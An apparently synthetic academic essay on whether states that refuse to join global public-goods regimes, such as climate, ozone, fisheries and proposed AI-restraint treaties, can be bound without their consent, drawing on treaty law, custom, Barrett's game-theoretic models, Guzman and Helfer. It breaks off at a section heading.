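# Can states that refuse to join be bound? Fair play, free riding and state consent in global public-goods regimes and AI restraint

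## State consent, public goods and the argument for binding holdouts

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialised states accepted limits on their greenhouse-gas emissions. The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it never formally accepted the treaty as binding. Its leaders objected, among other things, that the treaty set no caps for large developing states such as China and India. The states that accepted caps had to pay for their cuts. The United States also benefited from any warming those cuts avoided, but had no duty under the Protocol to do anything in return.

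Under international law, a state generally has only the obligations it has accepted, yet some of the things states most want depend on restraint by nearly all of them. This raises the question of whether states that benefit from a common effort can have a duty to contribute even if they never agreed to. The question is most acute for AI restraint, meaning agreed limits on developing the most dangerous AI systems, because a single state that kept building them could cause the harm that all the others had made sacrifices to prevent.

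A stable climate is a global public good because it benefits states whether or not they contribute to it, and one state's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Fish in the open ocean meet only the first condition, since it is hard to keep foreign fleets away from them, but a fish that one fleet catches is gone for everyone else. Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions or restraint while declining to do one's share. Economists model the temptation to free ride with a payoff table in which staying out is each state's best choice whatever the others do.

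A non-party is any state that has not accepted a given treaty, even if only because its parliament has not yet voted on it. A holdout is a state that knowingly declines to join or follow a regime whose members want it to take part. A party can also be a holdout if it loses a vote on a new rule and then refuses to follow it. A holdout is not necessarily a free rider, since a state that stayed out of a climate treaty but made equal cuts under its own laws would be bearing its share.

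### The consent rule

The standard statement of the rule is Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs how states make, change and end treaties. Under that article, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State" (a non-party) unless that state consents. Similarly, under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A parallel convention concluded in the 1980s, for treaties that involve international organisations, repeats the rule in its own Article 34. According to the commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), the drafters debated the principle little and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

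There are practical reasons for the rule. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Laurence Helfer (2007) points out that international law has few central means of punishing violators, so it relies on commitments that governments have made openly, putting their reputations at risk, and that domestic institutions have had a chance to review. Andrew Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, wants consent to matter less, but he accepts that if every affected state has agreed to a rule, each at least prefers it to the available alternatives. He doubts that acceptance predicts much about later conduct. Developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property because membership required it, and compliance has been a major issue.

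Article 34 withholds rights from outsiders as well as duties. Lawyers condense this into a Latin maxim, which the commentary chapter *Article 34* translates as "agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the second half in 1969. Matthew Craven's *The Ends of Consent* quotes its remark that a state which had not joined a convention, and tried to claim rights under it, would learn that it had none. For many treaties this is fair. A state that stays out of a tariff agreement takes on no obligations and gets no lower tariffs. But outsiders do benefit from a public good such as a cooler climate, because they need no legal right to enjoy it. The maxim is still correct about rights but wrong about who gains from the treaty, and the whole case against holdouts starts from that difference.

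The claim that consent is fundamental usually rests on two judgments. The older is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice. A French and a Turkish steamer had collided on the high seas, killing people aboard the Turkish ship, and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the prosecution. Turkey answered that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it, and the Court agreed with Turkey. The Court reasoned that the rules that bind states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in usages that states generally accept as law, and so a court may not presume restrictions on a state's independence. The burden of proof therefore falls on a holdout's critics, who have to find a rule that it is breaking.

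The second judgment is the International Court of Justice's 1986 decision in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, known as *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The Court declined to judge the build-up, holding that international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments except those the state itself accepts, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state.

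Writers often cite that sentence for more than it supports. Guzman quotes it in a footnote without the words about armaments, which makes a ruling on weapons read as if it covered all of international law. But the narrower reading is also a problem for anyone who wants to bind holdouts, since arms control is one of the fields where states depend most on each other's restraint.

*Nicaragua* also shows that a state can consent to a procedure and later be bound by an obligation it rejects. The United States contested jurisdiction, lost, and took no further part. The International Court of Justice held that a state that stays away remains a party to the case and is bound by the judgment. The Court's jurisdiction rested on consent that the United States had given years before, in a 1956 treaty with Nicaragua and in a general declaration. Whether this still counts as consent is disputed.

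Consent also cannot be the whole foundation of the law. Craven cites Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted early reports for the Vienna Convention and argued in 1957 that "it is not consent that makes consent binding." If a promise binds only because the promisor agreed that promises bind, that earlier agreement needs another behind it, and so on without end. At least one rule, that states must keep their agreements, therefore has to bind states whether or not they have consented to it. Samantha Besson, in *Consenting to International Law*, reports that most scholars now consider it outdated to see treaties as contracts between free wills. Yet she also finds that they, like most practitioners, still predominantly describe international obligations as "based" on consent.

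### Custom and the persistent objector

Custom is the main body of law that binds states without their express agreement. A state that had never signed any treaty on diplomats would still break the law if it jailed a foreign ambassador. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, sets out two conditions for a customary rule in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. There must be a general practice among states, and states must follow it because they accept it as law, rather than out of habit or courtesy. A rule that meets both conditions binds all states, including those that took no part in forming it.

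The *Lotus* judgment treated custom as an expression of states' will, on the view that a state tacitly agrees to a practice by going along with it. James Brierly, a British international lawyer whom Craven quotes, called implied consent "a fiction invented by the theorist". He had a point, since a government may stay silent because it agrees, but equally because it has no interest in the matter or no staff to follow it.

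A dissenting state can escape a customary rule as a persistent objector, but only if it openly opposes the rule while the rule is forming. Its objection must be clear and known to other states, and it loses the exemption if it lets the objection lapse. Custom can therefore bind indifferent or inattentive states, but it is a weak instrument against determined holdouts, which are the states that matter here. They have usually announced their refusal from the start, so they are best placed to claim the exemption.

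A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes custom. Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* confirms that Article 34 does not prevent this, and under Article 43 a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without the treaty. A general prohibition can become binding in this way, but it is harder to see how a numerical emissions cap could, because the figure differs from state to state and comes from a particular bargain.

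The other recognised exceptions are peremptory norms, from which no state may depart by agreement or objection; binding UN Security Council decisions; majority decisions in some international organisations; international tribunal rulings that extend a treaty beyond what its parties expected; and some cases in which a new state inherits its predecessor's treaties.

### Law, morality and pressure

Arguments about holdouts often confuse three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether international law binds the holdout to the regime's rules. The second is whether the holdout has a moral duty to contribute, regardless of the law. The third is whether other states may pressure it, and in what ways.

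An example from Guzman helps distinguish them. A state pollutes a river that flows into its neighbour. On his account, the upriver state breaks no law unless the two have made an agreement or some general rule applies. Most people would still say that it wrongs its neighbour. The downriver state may also try to buy it off or shame it into stopping, even without a legal duty to invoke. Guzman adds that the legal position still affects the outcome, because a state with a right to pollute has a stronger bargaining position. The pollution continues until somebody persuades that state to stop.

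Pressure can also create a new legal obligation. The European Union required Eastern European countries to ratify certain treaties before they could join. Helfer classes those ratifications as consensual as long as each country followed its own procedures for approving treaties, even if its leaders would never have ratified without the prospect of membership. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, but the article's wording does not extend to economic pressure. A holdout that gives in to a trade threat may therefore take on legally valid obligations, but whether anyone was morally entitled to make the threat remains an open question.

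### The argument for binding holdouts

The case for binding holdouts without their consent can take the following form.

1. The good is valuable to every state, the holdout included.
2. Other states bear costs to supply it, by paying or by restraining themselves under common rules.
3. The holdout benefits from what they do and bears no comparable cost.
4. Those who benefit from others' rule-governed sacrifices owe a fair share of the burden in return.
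5. That debt may be enforced whether or not the debtor consented to it.

The regime's members may therefore require the holdout to contribute its share without its agreement. The fourth premise is a version of a principle that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955. The argument's moral force comes mostly from this premise, because it offers a source of obligation other than consent.

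Even if the good benefits every state, that may not be enough for the argument, because a state's share of the cost can exceed its benefit. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 million dollars a year to a state whose assigned share is 40 million. If the state paid, it would be 30 million a year worse off than if the regime had never existed, and it could reasonably ask why it should pay for a bargain that suits others. Disputes over who owes what often depend on such figures, which the parties themselves estimate.

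Kyoto casts doubt on the third premise. Helfer judged that the Protocol had little hope of slowing climate change unless all the major emitters joined. If he was right, the largest holdout had received only a small benefit to reciprocate, partly because it had stayed out. In general, the more a regime depends on a particular state, the more harm that state does by refusing to join, and the less it benefits from the other states' efforts. An argument from benefits received is therefore weakest against the holdouts whose refusal does the most damage. It may be better to argue from the harm these states cause, but that argument needs different premises.

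Receiving a benefit is also different from accepting one, and no state can decline a stable climate. If merely receiving a good created an obligation, any group of states could bind the others by supplying something that nobody had asked for. A defender of the argument has to say what else is needed, perhaps that the holdout knows of the benefit and judges it worth the contribution required.

The last premise needs its own defence, because the existence of a debt does not settle who may collect it. Within a state, a creditor goes to court and may not just take the debtor's property. Between states, usually no court can hear the claim unless the debtor has accepted its jurisdiction, so the contributors would have to decide whether the holdout owes a debt, set its size and collect it themselves. Even a state that admitted it ought to contribute might object to that arrangement. And even if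 all five premises held, Article 34 would still apply, because a moral debt does not make a state a party to a treaty. The argument could at most justify pressure on the holdout or a change in the law.

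## When staying out is free riding, and what the consent rule costs

The case for binding holdouts assumes that a state outside a regime benefits from the sacrifices of the states inside it. A simple game shows when that is true. Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves, for instance by closing coal plants. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, a gain of 1. Each act of restraint therefore produces a total gain of 10, far more than the loss of 3.5. But the state that restrains itself gets only 1 of that gain, so it ends up 2.5 worse off than if it had not, whatever the other nine do.

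| Number of states that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

If all ten states restrain themselves, each gets 6.5. A lone holdout gets 9, because it benefits from the other nine states' restraint without restraining itself. Every state has the same incentive to hold out, so none restrains itself and all of them get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each player does best by refusing even though all would be better off if nobody refused.

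### How far a treaty helps

A treaty can help because its members decide together. If no court or police force can enforce it, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving it or cheating on it. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) has a simpler version of the reasoning, in which states first decide whether to join. The members then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

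With the payoffs above, the treaty ends up with four members. Three members would each lose 0.5 by restraining themselves, so they would agree to do nothing. Four members each gain 0.5, and none of them leaves, because the other three would then give up their restraint and the leaver's payoff would fall to 0. A fifth state stays out because it gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of one state's restraint divided by the benefit that restraint brings each member, here 3.5 divided by 1. The formula is Barrett's, but the figures are only an illustration. In his own example, two states out of five join.

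The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, for a total of 26. Full participation would have produced 65.

The members cannot credibly threaten to abandon all restraint unless everyone joins. If the threat were believable, all ten states would join. But if one state refused anyway, the other nine would get 5.5 each by carrying on and 0 by stopping, so they would carry on, and the holdout can work this out in advance. Barrett therefore requires a treaty to be "collectively rational", meaning that it cannot rest on a threat that the members would together prefer to drop. He finds a similar limit when states face the same choice every year and can punish a defector later. With these payoffs, that version of the model also allows full cooperation among at most four states.

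Barrett's most discouraging result is that states cooperate least where they have most to gain. If the cost of restraint rises to 9.5, all ten states join, but each gains only 0.5. If it falls to 1.5, full participation would be worth 85 in total, yet only two states join and the total is 17. Barrett applies this result to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, which nearly every country has joined. He argues that a ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted, so the additional gain from cooperation was small. The Protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, which he thinks deterred free riding. However, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that trade restrictions strong enough for a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

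Barrett gets these results in this version of the model by assuming that every state obeys any treaty it has joined. The treaty still has only four members, and stricter policing of them would not bring in the other six states.

The model is deliberately narrow, as Barrett acknowledges. Its states are identical, while a real climate treaty among the four largest emitters would cover much more than four tenths of the problem. It also leaves out trade and side payments, which might bring in more members. But in the situation it describes, the consent rule is hard to defend even from the outsiders' point of view. Each of the six outsiders gets 4 and would get 6.5 if some authority required all ten states to restrain themselves. Nobody would lose. The outsiders refuse to join only because each decides for itself alone, and its joining would not bring in the rest.

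Compulsion would affect a lone holdout facing nine restrained states differently. Its net benefit would fall from 9 to 6.5, but it would still be 6.5 better off than without the regime. Whether compulsion harms this state depends on which comparison matters, and the state has a weak claim to keep a benefit of 9 that it enjoys only because nine others restrain themselves.

### Goods that a refusal destroys

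In the ten-state game the benefits add up, so one refusal slightly reduces everyone's benefit, and the holdout still receives the rest. Climate change works roughly the same way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Any country's cuts help, and no single refusal cancels the others' cuts. But public goods differ in how much depends on each contributor. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) compares climate change with polio, asteroids and international time, which each involve different incentives.

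Polio eradication is a weakest-link good, since its supply depends on the country that does least. As long as the virus circulates somewhere, it can spread back to other countries, so they have to keep vaccinating. Suppose each of the ten states gets 10 if all of them do their part and nothing if even one does not, and that doing its part still costs each state 3.5. Full participation is worth 6.5 to each state, as before, but a lone holdout now gets 0 instead of 9, and the other nine each lose the 3.5 they spent. No state can gain by free riding, so a state that values the good and trusts the others to do their part will do its own.

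A state might still refuse because it doubts that the others will deliver, because it has no working health service, because the good is worth less to it than the effort, or because it hopes that someone will pay it to agree. In each case it takes no benefit from the others' efforts, because its refusal has destroyed the benefit. The others can therefore complain only about the damage, which is the 3.5 that each of the nine wasted and the 6.5 that each could have had. A state is partly to blame for the waste if it encouraged the others to begin and then backed out. If it announced its refusal at the start, it has only declined to help create something, and anyone who calls that a wrong must first show that it had a duty to help.

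The two kinds of good can also overlap. A country with a weak vaccination programme free rides on its neighbours' programmes, because fewer infected travellers arrive, even while it prevents eradication. Agreements on what states should not do, which Barrett discusses as mutual restraint, can also follow either pattern. If ten states agree to catch fewer fish, each one's restraint adds to the stock. If they agree not to build a weapon that would let its owner dominate the others, one violation could make everyone else's restraint pointless. This difference will matter later, when we consider which pattern AI restraint follows.

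Deflecting an asteroid needs only a single best effort, because one capable state can protect everybody. Suppose a deflection costs 8 and is worth 10 to each of ten states. One state will pay and come out 2 ahead, while the other nine get 10 each for nothing. Those nine are free riding, but the asteroid still misses unless every capable state waits for another to act. If the deflection costs 30, no state will pay for it alone, though four could pay 7.5 each and all come out ahead. Once the cost is covered, further contributions make nobody safer, so the only reason to demand them is fairness.

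Pure coordination problems require almost no enforcement. States benefit from a common system of time because it is common, and a country that kept its own would mostly inconvenience itself. Guzman's example is the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which harmonised rules for air travel down to the tagging of luggage. States wanted to work together and only had to agree on how. Some designers of public-goods treaties try to reproduce this structure. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking a public good to trade cooperation can at best turn the problem into one of coordination.

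### Guzman's case against the consent rule

In *Against Consent*, Guzman argues that the consent rule, besides allowing free riding, blocks changes that would benefit states as a group but leave one of them worse off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. Since a state will not normally agree to a net loss, the consent rule limits international law to Pareto improvements, and Guzman thinks the world loses a great deal as a result.

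He illustrates the point with a polluting state and its neighbour but gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose stricter standards would cost the polluter 60 million dollars a year, give it cleaner air worth 20 million, and give its neighbour benefits worth 70 million. Together the two countries would gain 30 million. But the polluter would lose 40 million, so it refuses, and under the consent rule the pollution continues.

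The neighbour could pay the polluter to agree. Any sum between 40 and 70 million leaves both better off, and at 55 million each gains 15 million. Suitable payments can turn any Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement. Guzman connects this to the Coase theorem, which holds that parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs are low enough. If they were always that low, the consent rule would not block any worthwhile agreement. It would only affect who pays, and in this example the state that suffers the pollution would pay the state that causes it.

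Bargaining between states is often difficult, though, and it becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose the 70 million in benefits goes to seven neighbours at 10 million each. Somebody has to collect at least 40 million from them, but each would rather let the other six pay, so the free-rider problem returns. The polluter also has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Guzman gives trade as an example. Twenty-three states negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) after the Second World War. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members when he wrote, and the round of talks it had launched in 2001 showed no sign of agreement. Later economists have tried to build payments into treaties from the start. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that would, on its analysis, give countries reasons to join a climate treaty, stay in it and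 comply.

Some agreements need no such payments. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, let each country keep the postage it collected and required it to deliver foreign mail without charge. Delivering that mail cost money, but being able to write abroad was worth far more, and virtually every country is a member.

Negotiators can also combine two issues so that each side gains on one of them. Developing countries had repeatedly refused stronger protection for patents and copyrights because they benefited from cheap access to foreign inventions. They accepted it in the 1990s, when the TRIPS agreement became part of the package that created the World Trade Organization. On the favourable reading, they gave way on intellectual property in return for better access to rich countries' markets, and both sides gained. Guzman also sets out a harsher reading, in which they consented because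 powerful states had removed the option of leaving things as they were. The old GATT system was about to disappear, so a country that rejected TRIPS would have been outside the trading system altogether. Guzman compares this to a thief who offers a choice between your money and your life. On this reading, developing countries may not have ended up better off than before.

### Fisheries and the removal of the status quo

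Guzman's longest example is ocean fishing. Each fleet keeps what it catches, while every fishing nation shares the damage to the stock. Each state therefore does best if it fishes freely while the others accept quotas. Handing the decision to an international organisation does not help, because the same state will prefer to stay out of it. At a UN conference in 1958, governments agreed that overfishing threatened some stocks, but they could agree on little more than requiring states that fish near another country's waters to negotiate with it about conservation.

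The solution came from states that acted without waiting for agreement. Shortly after the conference, Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights within twelve miles of its coast. When British boats ignored the claim, Iceland cut their lines, boarded ships and detained fishermen, and in 1961 Britain recognised the limit. Iceland extended its claim to 50 miles in 1972. The International Court of Justice ruled in Britain's favour in 1974, but Iceland claimed 200 miles the next year, and Britain eventually accepted that too. By 1982, 55 states claimed exclusive economic zones of 200 miles and another 22 claimed fishing zones of the same width. Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed such extensions but could not stop them. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention made the 200-mile zone part of a general treaty.

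Coastal states now had a reason to conserve fish that only they could catch, but the old problem remained where stocks crossed the line. Spain and Portugal rejected a regional quota for turbot off eastern Canada, and in 1995 Canadian vessels seized a Spanish ship, the *Estai*, 245 nautical miles from Newfoundland. Cooperation over the stock came only after a tense standoff. Canada had prepared for a legal challenge by excluding disputes of this kind from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, two days before it adopted the law that authorised such boardings.

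Guzman concludes that states sometimes agree once they can no longer keep the status quo, but he limits how far this applies. Iceland could keep other fleets away from its fish, but no country can reserve a share of a stable climate for itself. Removing the status quo also requires enough power to change the other side's options. And success does not show that the change was fair or lawful, since Iceland persisted after losing in court.

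### The defences of consent and Guzman's proposal

One defence of the consent rule is that states will ignore rules they have not accepted. Guzman replies that a rule can be worth having even if people often break it. War crimes occur in nearly every significant conflict, but the prohibition is still worthwhile if it makes them rarer. He notes that a legal system that only required people to breathe would have perfect compliance, but nobody would want it for that reason. His argument works well for prohibitions where each act of obedience does some good, but less well for weakest-link goods, where compliance by nine states out of ten may achieve nothing. Helfer also sees a trade-off, because procedures that bind more states may make fewer of them willing to obey.

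Others defend consent by arguing that rules imposed on a state lack legitimacy. Guzman answers that hardly any other system of government requires unanimity. In a national legislature, it would give every small group a veto, which most people would call undemocratic. An old rule can also come to seem illegitimate if a few states stop most others from replacing it. But the comparison is incomplete. Citizens who lose a vote usually had a say in choosing the legislature and can try to replace it at the next election, while states have no comparable world legislature. Guzman also says the appeal to legitimacy is somewhat circular, since rules made without consent seem illegitimate partly because states are so reluctant to give consent up.

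Guzman gives more room to the defence based on welfare. If every affected state agrees to a rule, that is the best available evidence that the rule will do more good than harm. He accepts this, but points out that requiring consent also stops many good rules, and he sees no reason to think that it strikes the right balance. The requirement protects a state from new duties but often leaves it exposed to harm from others, including through agreements it has not joined. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, consented to its practices, but most other countries bear the cost. Similarly, when no treaty restricts pollution, the neighbours who breathe it never agreed to it.

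Guzman's proposal is modest. He has some sympathy for a world legislature that could outvote dissenting states, but considers it utopian because states would have to consent to create it. He also finds custom too hard to direct and the Security Council too dependent on its veto-holding members. He places more hope in international organisations and, to a lesser extent, tribunals, which already produce soft law: standards that guide and judge states' conduct without legally binding them. He wants organisations to issue such standards more boldly, and governments and commentators to put more pressure on states that ignore them. Ignoring the standards would still be legal, so Article 34 could stay as it is.

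Guzman expects the change to matter mostly where a valuable policy imposes small costs on a few countries. He opposes unlimited delegation and thinks the state should remain the main political unit. He admits that organisations will sometimes make mistakes and that overriding them will normally take unanimous consent, so a bad standard could be as hard to remove as a bad treaty.

### When a holdout expects to lose

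Guzman makes a strong case that the consent rule prevents large overall gains, but it does not follow that a state is obliged to accept a new rule that would make it worse off. In the earlier example, the polluter would lose 40 million dollars and its neighbour would gain 70 million. Suppose that flooding an inhabited valley for a reservoir would likewise lose a poor country 40 million and bring its richer neighbours 70 million in electricity. The total gain is 30 million in both cases, but few people would say that the poor country must give up its valley without compensation. If the polluter's refusal seems worse, the reason must be something other than the total, most likely that the polluter is already harming its neighbour.

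The Kaldor-Hicks standard is especially weak as a source of obligation because it requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. Losers who are actually compensated have much less reason to object, but it is hard to see why the mere possibility of compensation should matter to a state that is left worse off. Measuring gains and losses in money also obscures how much more a million dollars means to a poor country than to a rich one.

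A defender of nonconsensual rules could answer that a country that loses 40 million on one rule may gain more on the next ten, so every state could come out ahead in the long run under a system that sometimes overrules it. The system would then be a Pareto improvement after all, and states would have a good reason to agree to it. But this argument depends on losses falling on different states at different times. A country that depends on coal exports could lose repeatedly as climate rules tighten, and gains to other countries would not compensate it.

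The difference between losing and free riding is clearest in the ten-state game. Suppose each act of restraint is worth only 0.2 to one of the states. If all ten restrain themselves, that state gains 2 but gives up 3.5, a net loss of 1.5. Without any regime it would have 0, and if it stays out while the others restrain themselves, it gets 1.8. From outside it looks like a free rider, since it refuses to contribute and benefits from what the others do. But a free rider would rather contribute the full 3.5 than have no regime, and wants the others to contribute in its place. This state would rather have no regime than give up 3.5, so its refusal to do so does not make it a free rider. It may still owe something for the 1.8 it receives, and a share below 2 would leave it better off than with no regime.

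Guzman raises the same possibility about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. He suggests that one or more of them may have preferred no treaty to membership, because their weapons mattered more to them than other states' restraint.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a free rider from a state that the regime would really hurt, because a free rider has an incentive to claim the same harm. One test is to offer a treaty that binds nobody unless everybody joins. A free rider should join, because it could no longer get the benefit without contributing, while a state that really expects a net loss will refuse. Guzman warns that this makes the treaty fragile, since one such refusal leaves everyone without it. By Barrett's reasoning, a free rider may also refuse if it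 expects the others to go ahead without it.

A side payment is a safer test. Suppose the nine other states offered the unusual state 2 for joining, or about 0.22 each, for restraint that is worth 1 to each of them. Membership would then leave that state with 0.5, which is better than having no regime. If it still refused, to keep the 1.8 it gets by staying out, it could no longer say that joining would leave it worse off than it would be with no regime, and the charge of free riding would be justified.

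## Legal procedures that bind states to rules they did not accept

A state can come under an obligation that it voted against, or never voted on, because it belongs to an organisation that can impose it. Helfer calls this nonconsensual lawmaking, which he defines as creating an obligation that binds a party to a treaty or a member of an international organisation even though that state has not ratified or otherwise accepted it. He expressly excludes the effects of treaties on non-parties. The procedures he describes can therefore bind a state outside a regime only if that state also belongs to a larger body that can impose obligations on it.

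### The Security Council

For almost every state, that larger body is the United Nations. Its Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. All UN members promise in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council give binding orders when it finds a threat to the peace, and back them with sanctions or force.

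Before 2001, the UN Security Council had issued binding orders of this kind only in particular conflicts. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required all UN members to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them safe haven. The resolution's main provisions came from a convention on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. Governments that had not joined the convention, whether from reluctance or delay, were now bound by its core duties. The Council also created a Counter-Terrorism Committee and required every member to report to it, whereas the existing antiterrorism conventions had no monitoring procedure.

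In April 2004 the Council used the same method in Resolution 1540, which obliges all UN members to prevent terrorist groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

### Majority votes and silence

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten existing restrictions without ratifying anything new. Under Article 2(9), they must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment, for example to the timetable for phasing out a chemical. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted no. If 100 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote, the developing countries have the 100 votes needed for two-thirds, but they cannot pass a proposal unless at least 26 industrialised countries agree.

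When Helfer wrote, the parties had made every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule may still have had some effect, since a government that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to compromise. But nobody had tested the rule on a party determined to refuse.

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, voting power depends largely on how much each member pays in. Certain amendments to its rules bind all members once three-fifths of them, holding 85 per cent of the votes, have approved. Such an amendment would bind seventy small members with 14 per cent of the votes between them even if they all refused it. The United States, with over 16 per cent, can block any amendment.

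Many treaties instead use tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states reject it by a deadline. Some of these treaties also let an individual state exempt itself by objecting in time. A government that does nothing is treated as having agreed, so states that want to stay out must act.

Treaty designers rarely drop both the need for consensus and the need for each state to ratify. Helfer finds that when a majority can adopt an amendment, each state usually still has to ratify it, and when silence counts as acceptance, the members have usually adopted the text by consensus. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, likewise finds few organisations that can formally bind dissenters, apart from the Security Council and the parties to the Montreal Protocol.

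### Tribunals that remove a reservation

Judges can also bind a state to something it refused. A state that joins a treaty may attach a reservation, a statement that it rejects a provision or accepts it only in part. Most treaties allow a reservation only if it is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Suppose a state joins a human rights treaty but reserves the right to detain suspects without bringing them before a judge, and a tribunal later finds that reservation invalid. The tribunal could decide that the state never validly joined, or that it joined without the provision on detention. Or it could sever the reservation, which means striking it out and holding the state to the whole treaty.

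When a state ratifies a treaty with an invalid reservation, many human rights tribunals sever the reservation, so the state must obey the provision it rejected. No other state has to vote for this. Defenders reply that states ratified these treaties knowing that tribunals would interpret them in ways nobody could foresee. Some governments do not accept that argument. The United States, the United Kingdom and France formally objected when the UN Human Rights Committee, an expert body that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, claimed the power to judge reservations and decide their legal consequences.

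In 2002, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded that the United States was bound by a ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors, even though it had persistently objected to the ban. Such an objection normally exempts a state from a customary rule, but the Commission concluded that this ban had become a peremptory norm, which allows no such exemption.

### Why a bound state might still refuse

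Helfer names two weaknesses of treaty law. A participation deficit arises when affected states stay out of a treaty, and a compliance deficit arises when bound states do not obey it. Nonconsensual lawmaking reduces the participation deficit by definition, but it may increase the compliance deficit, because a state that disliked a rule before the vote will probably still dislike it afterwards.

Such a state could try to renegotiate, but it has just lost the argument. It could withdraw, but it would lose the other benefits of membership, and Helfer finds it hard to imagine a state leaving the World Trade Organization over one adverse ruling. He thinks disobedience will often harm the state least, especially if others would struggle to detect it. The possibility of losing future votes can also deter states from joining, so negotiators may have to offer them weaker duties at the start.

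The games in the previous section show when a binding rule is likely to work. In the coal-plant game, if nine states outvote the tenth and order it to close its plants, the tenth is legally bound to do so but still gains 2.5 by secretly keeping them open.

In the weakest-link game, a state is willing to do its part but needs assurance that the others will do theirs. Game theorists call a similar problem a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. In the weakest-link game, an order that binds every state can provide that assurance, and Helfer expects it to improve both participation and compliance.

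He adds that compliance also depends on the institutions around a rule. Members are more likely to comply if breaking the rule means losing benefits reserved for those that follow it, or if powerful states pressure violators. Regular meetings and reports may gradually change what governments want.

### Terrorism, the environment and human rights

Helfer is most optimistic about counterterrorism. A bank that accepts terrorists' money in one country can defeat the asset freezes in all the others, so the problem resembles a stag hunt. By April 2007, 156 states had ratified the convention on terrorist financing, compared with four when the Security Council acted. By early 2005, states had reportedly frozen or seized $147 million belonging to 435 people and groups linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, though Helfer cautions that these figures may be inflated.

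This evidence is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the binding vote. The September 11 attacks gave governments their own reasons to act, the United States pressed them to comply, and an international task force blacklisted countries with weak financial controls. Helfer acknowledges that attacks continued. He also considers weakest-link models, in which some states lack the means to protect themselves while others face little danger and would rather not spend the money. A binding order does not give the first group the means they lack. Resolution 1373 had not provided for technical help, but the Counter-Terrorism Committee started giving it as it learned what was preventing compliance.

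Environmental treaties are harder because many of them have the incentives of the coal-plant game. If new technology has made a stricter limit worthwhile for every state, a majority vote only speeds up its adoption. If some states would still lose more than they gain from the limit, the vote turns open free riders into members with a reason to cheat. The Montreal Protocol reduces that temptation by giving developing countries money and technology, which they can lose if they break the rules. After Mauritania failed to comply, the other parties took away its developing-country status and the associated benefits.

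Human rights are the least promising field on Helfer's account. A government can stop torture in its own prisons whatever its neighbours do, so it usually needs no assurance about their conduct and often gains little from their compliance. Some governments ratify under pressure or to improve their reputation, and a tribunal that expands their duties gives them more to resist. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights treaties or from the jurisdiction of tribunals whose rulings had in effect abolished the death penalty there. The European Union pressed them not to carry out executions, but the United States was more sympathetic, and they successfully resisted.

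### Whether joining counts as consent

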